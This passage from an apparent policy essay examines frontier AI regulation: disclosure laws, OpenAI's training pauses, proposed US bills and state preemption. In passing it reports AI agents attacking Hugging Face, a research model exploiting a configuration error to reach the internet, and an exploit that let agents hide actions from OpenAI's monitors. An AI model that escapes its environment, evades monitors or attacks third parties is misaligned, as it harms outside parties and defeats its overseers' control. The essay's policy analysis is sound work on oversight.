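Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued for collective action. He wrote in a September essay that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail humans*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until companies shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, takes the essay to mean that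 OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary but couldn't solve the problem alone.

### Are these limits as serious as they look?

Defenders of transparency argue that information gives other people a reason to act, which is a good answer to the charge that it stops nobody. The Associated Press reported that California's lawsuit draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations can now repair the damage or take legal action themselves.

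This kind of pressure works slowly, though. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. On METR's original trend, the length of tasks that AI could complete would have doubled in that time.

Several developers also paused work in 2026 without a legal order, and OpenAI's pauses are well documented. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the early evidence about Astra as a further concern. The company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

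OpenAI paused training a second time in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

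These pauses count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, because OpenAI gave up some training time while its rivals were free to continue. But both pauses were short, and both came after an agent had escaped. OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when its defences were good enough to start again. It is also hard to know how much disclosure contributed, since a company whose agents had just attacked a third party might have paused even if nobody had found out.

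There is also evidence against runaway acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside their companies. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could do inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

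Naam's finding and METR's can both be true. METR acknowledges that its Anthropic estimate may exaggerate the real improvement and concerns tasks whose results are easy to check. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, not as an independent researcher. A runaway process would require each improvement to keep making the next one faster, so even a real doubling of the pace wouldn't be enough. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about that.

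If Naam is right, quarterly reports may be frequent enough for some years. His argument is also an example of why disclosure is useful, because he couldn't have made it without the companies' data. He says he used little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't released anything as detailed. A law requiring every large developer to publish comparable figures would help determine how quickly the other rules need to work.

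### What could better transparency fix?

Late reporting is the easiest problem to fix. A law could require companies to report important internal events confidentially when they happen, rather than on fixed dates. Triggers might include a model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds, or AI taking over a stated share of the developer's research. A company that can reach a conclusion one night and publish it the next day, as OpenAI did with Astra, can't easily argue that prompt reporting is impractical.

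Outside evaluators working inside the company could shorten the delay further. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models during training and internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months on questions such as whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. These terms are better than those for METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

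Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the terms still fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, and Transluce sees only what the company approves in advance. Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these restrictions appear in the assessors' own announcements.

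Transparency can only partly remedy ignorance about what models are doing. Outsiders can find things that a company has missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Companies could also publish how often their monitors fail in tests, so that readers can judge how far to trust a low incident count. But if nobody can reliably read a model's reasoning, letting more people read it won't solve the problem. Solving it takes research into better methods, or a decision not to build models that are so hard to monitor.

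Current access rules make this worse by requiring evaluators to know in advance what they are looking for. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence says that when METR prepared its report on loss-of-control risks at four companies, each question needed an obvious link to the risk, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the essay's METR author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

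The essay's ideal is "total research transparency", under which almost everyone could see the research that an AI company's staff can see. The idea comes from a plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. By the essay's own account, such transparency would wipe out enormously valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead over China. No company or country is likely to accept those losses alone. Transparency can help countries check that everyone is keeping to an agreement, but they would have to make the agreement first.

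More information about a danger doesn't give anyone the authority to stop it. Suppose that on 2 September an evaluator with complete access had concluded that Astra was too dangerous to release, and had published all the evidence that afternoon. Under SB 53, OpenAI could still have released Astra the next day, as long as it followed its own framework.

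## What would governments need in order to act on what they learn?

To delay a release like Astra's, a government would need legal authority and enough evidence to justify the decision. Transparency rules can supply some of that evidence. The table lists six powers a government could use after disclosure, from weakest to strongest, and the information each depends on.

| Power | What officials need to know | Where they can learn it |
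|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | That something happened, and roughly when | Incident reports, whistleblowers |
| Investigate a company | Which systems, records and staff to ask about | Whistleblowers, detailed incident reports |
| Order corrections | What the company had to do, and where it fell short | Safety frameworks, audits |
| Require testing before release | That a model is coming, and how its developer has tested it | Advance notice, which no state law requires |
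| Stop a particular model | That this model could soon cause serious harm | Outside evaluations, summaries of internal-use risk |
| License development | What a safe developer does | Years of evaluations, audits and incident reports |

Officials have to suspect something before they can subpoena records. They need advance notice to test a model before release, but California's transparency report comes out only when the model does. To stop a model, they need evidence of future harm. The developer will usually conclude in its own report that the model is safe enough, so officials also need an evaluator who has used the model and can disagree.

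Licensing demands the most from a government, which must know what to require. Some legislators would go ahead with licensing anyway. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

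### What governments can already do

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had more of these powers than any American agency, and it can go as far as withdrawing a model from the market. But it may not be able to act on a model that a company uses only for its own research.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in the United States for testing models before release. According to ML Strategies, if a model exceeds classified thresholds for cyber capability, its developer may give government agencies access to it for up to 30 days before its wider release. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

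The White House finished the testing framework by early August but kept it secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but the public knows nothing else about that review.

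Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy, arguing that the reviews give the government a head start on new ways to attack and defend computers, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy (2026) replies in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. Under the same approach, a developer could find out whether its model needed a review without learning how to pass it.

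The scheme has also been less voluntary in practice than on paper. In its first two months, according to De Mooy, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI spent two weeks releasing GPT-5.6 only to selected organisations. The government published no criteria for either restriction. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. His prediction that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard was too pessimistic, because OpenAI went on to release both GPT-5.6 and Astra.

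*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases". The two known cases fit that description, but the secrecy makes it hard to tell how many others there have been.

The White House Accord of September 2026 leaves open when the government may step in. Leading developers promised to run strong internal controls, give an internal team the authority to carry them out, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the Accord's flexibility but objects that companies still don't know when, how or on what grounds the government can intervene. The Accord isn't legally enforceable, but the Federal Trade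 Commission might be able to punish a company that made these promises publicly and then broke them.

### What Congress is considering

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix several weaknesses in the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer comply by promising almost nothing. Developers would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. But the Under Secretary couldn't lower the compute threshold, only raise it, even if more efficient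 training made smaller models dangerous.

The biggest companies would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. Its staff would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including those for internal models, and report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard gives assessors little guidance on how to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of mass deaths.

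The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

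The FRONTIER Act defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, the Secretary could argue that a risk is imminent even when the disaster isn't close.

Anthropic's rival draft, which it has shared privately with members of Congress, would require a judge's approval before the government could block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The Commerce Department would have to seek the order from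 a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

This is narrower than what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted in June. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he argued then for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with its own power to block unsafe models. The same article describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that AI companies would fund and the government would oversee. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

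The American AI Security Act would make government testing compulsory from the start. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The agency could extend the review once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

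Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, has published an outline but not yet a bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the choice of NIST because its standards are usually voluntary. But these standards would hardly be voluntary if developers had to meet them before releasing a model.

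None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the National Law Review expects Cantwell to chair the Senate committee that handles much of this legislation. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Lau and colleagues count 56 Democrats. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means at least 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, about 31 Republicans in the House.

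### One discovery under eight schemes

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a very large developer finds that an internal model can carry out serious cyberattacks on power grids without human help. The model hasn't escaped or hurt anyone, and the company plans to release it on 1 April. The table treats every proposal as if it were already law and working.

| Scheme | Who learns of the danger, and when | Who could stop what |
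|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (New York and Illinois are similar) | A state agency, in the next internal-use summary, normally within three months | Nobody, if the company follows its framework |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office, in a report before the European release | The Commission could restrict or withdraw the released model |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies, if the company volunteers, from about 2 March | Nobody under the order itself |
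| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, from the verification organisation, within 72 hours if it finds the danger imminent | The Secretary of Commerce could stop development, internal use or release |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, from a registered evaluator, within 72 hours if the evaluator finds the danger imminent | A federal judge could stop release or use |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, during its review, which would end by 31 March or 30 April if it began at once | The company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release |
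| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department, by 8 March | Nobody |
| Cantwell's outline | The federal government, "promptly" | The company would need to pass an audit before release |

The FRONTIER Act shares a gap with California's law. Under the Act, a dangerous ability doesn't count as a critical safety incident, so finding one doesn't start the company's own 72-hour deadline. The company would have to mention the danger in its next quarterly summary, but until then the Commerce Department would depend on the verification organisation to notice it.

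The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers of models designated by the Commerce Department seven days to report capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious reports within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Moran's bill would not give officials the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would, but it may leave them waiting for the information that Moran's bill would provide, so Congress could combine the two.

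If the Secretary of Commerce served a provisional order on 8 March, it could last until 22 April, and a final order issued that day would run until 21 July. The order could keep the model from customers but let the company's security staff use it to find and fix flaws. Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained largely on this one's outputs, so the company couldn't avoid it by distilling the model into a new one.

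The case of Astra suggests how long a compulsory review might delay a release. If OpenAI had submitted the model to the NSA on 7 August, when it announced its concerns, the review could have lasted until 6 September, or 6 October with an extension. That would have delayed the release by between three and 33 days.

### The case against stronger powers

**Officials will make mistakes.** Suppose they review 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and that they stop a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. On average they would stop 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about two-thirds of their orders to stop a model would be wrong.

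Supporters can reply that the two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful. If officials stop a safe model by mistake, the company loses weeks of sales, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. This argument is stronger for short orders than for long ones, and it assumes that officials are reasonably competent. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, cites reports that staff at the government's own AI testing centre were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's models in 2026. ARI proposes giving the government permanent examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervisory teams for the largest banks.

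**A president could punish enemies and reward friends.** The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing on a provisional order, but could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A hostile administration could keep a critic's new model off the market for 45 days on weak evidence.

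Faster court review would reduce that danger. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's draft would protect better against political abuse, because no order would take effect until a judge agreed. But it would be slower in an emergency, and Anthropic has an interest in limiting a power that the government has already used against it.

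The risk of abuse exists even without a new law, as the 19-day shutdown showed. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help, although an administration could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as export control.

**A slow government review can hold up a model's release.** Gottheimer's bill would let a company release its model if the government misses a 60-day deadline. The drawback is that dangerous models would be released whenever an understaffed NSA failed to finish reviewing them in time. If companies had to wait for approval instead, officials could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the review. Gottheimer's choice seems better for a new system, provided officials can still issue an emergency order if they find something alarming after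 the deadline.

**American companies could fall behind.** If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling about every four months, it will grow by about 40% in 60 days. But a developer can keep doing research while the NSA reviews a finished model, so it would mainly lose sales. An order to stop development would hurt it much more, because rivals could catch up. Hassabis would apply his tests to models from every country, but as TechCentral points out, he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Competition is therefore a strong argument against long, unilateral pauses in development but a fairly weak one against a 30-day review before release.

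### Should federal law override the states?

A federal law could set a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them. Obernolte and Trahan began with a ceiling in a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Those laws included the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), states could still have regulated AI products after deployment and applied their general laws.

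FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped release the draft, arguing that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete and would put the country behind China. That patchwork is still mostly hypothetical for frontier safety, because only three states have frontier safety laws and two of them largely copied California's. Her argument would be stronger if states started to require conflicting tests or different forms for the same incident.

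Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft bill's override of state law a "generational mistake", because states have acted on technology while Congress stalled. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought the override was so broad that the bill as written would do more harm than good.

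The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three existing laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) as targets, despite the word "new". State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal law. California's case against OpenAI rests on general laws, which the bill does not affect. SB 53's whistleblower protections also appear to fall outside the three areas.

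However, this override has no expiry date. On a plain reading, states would also lose the power to enforce their own rules before the federal ones had started. The bill doesn't delay the override, but it gives developers a year to publish a federal safety framework and the Under Secretary up to 180 days to set up incident reporting. Legislators could close this gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement took effect.

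Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws in the same three areas. ARI prefers a federal floor, under which a company that followed the federal rules would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule. This would remove duplicate paperwork while letting states set stricter rules.

Since the election, Congress has become less likely to pass a federal ceiling on state AI rules. The National Law Review finds that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, which no state law specifically covers.
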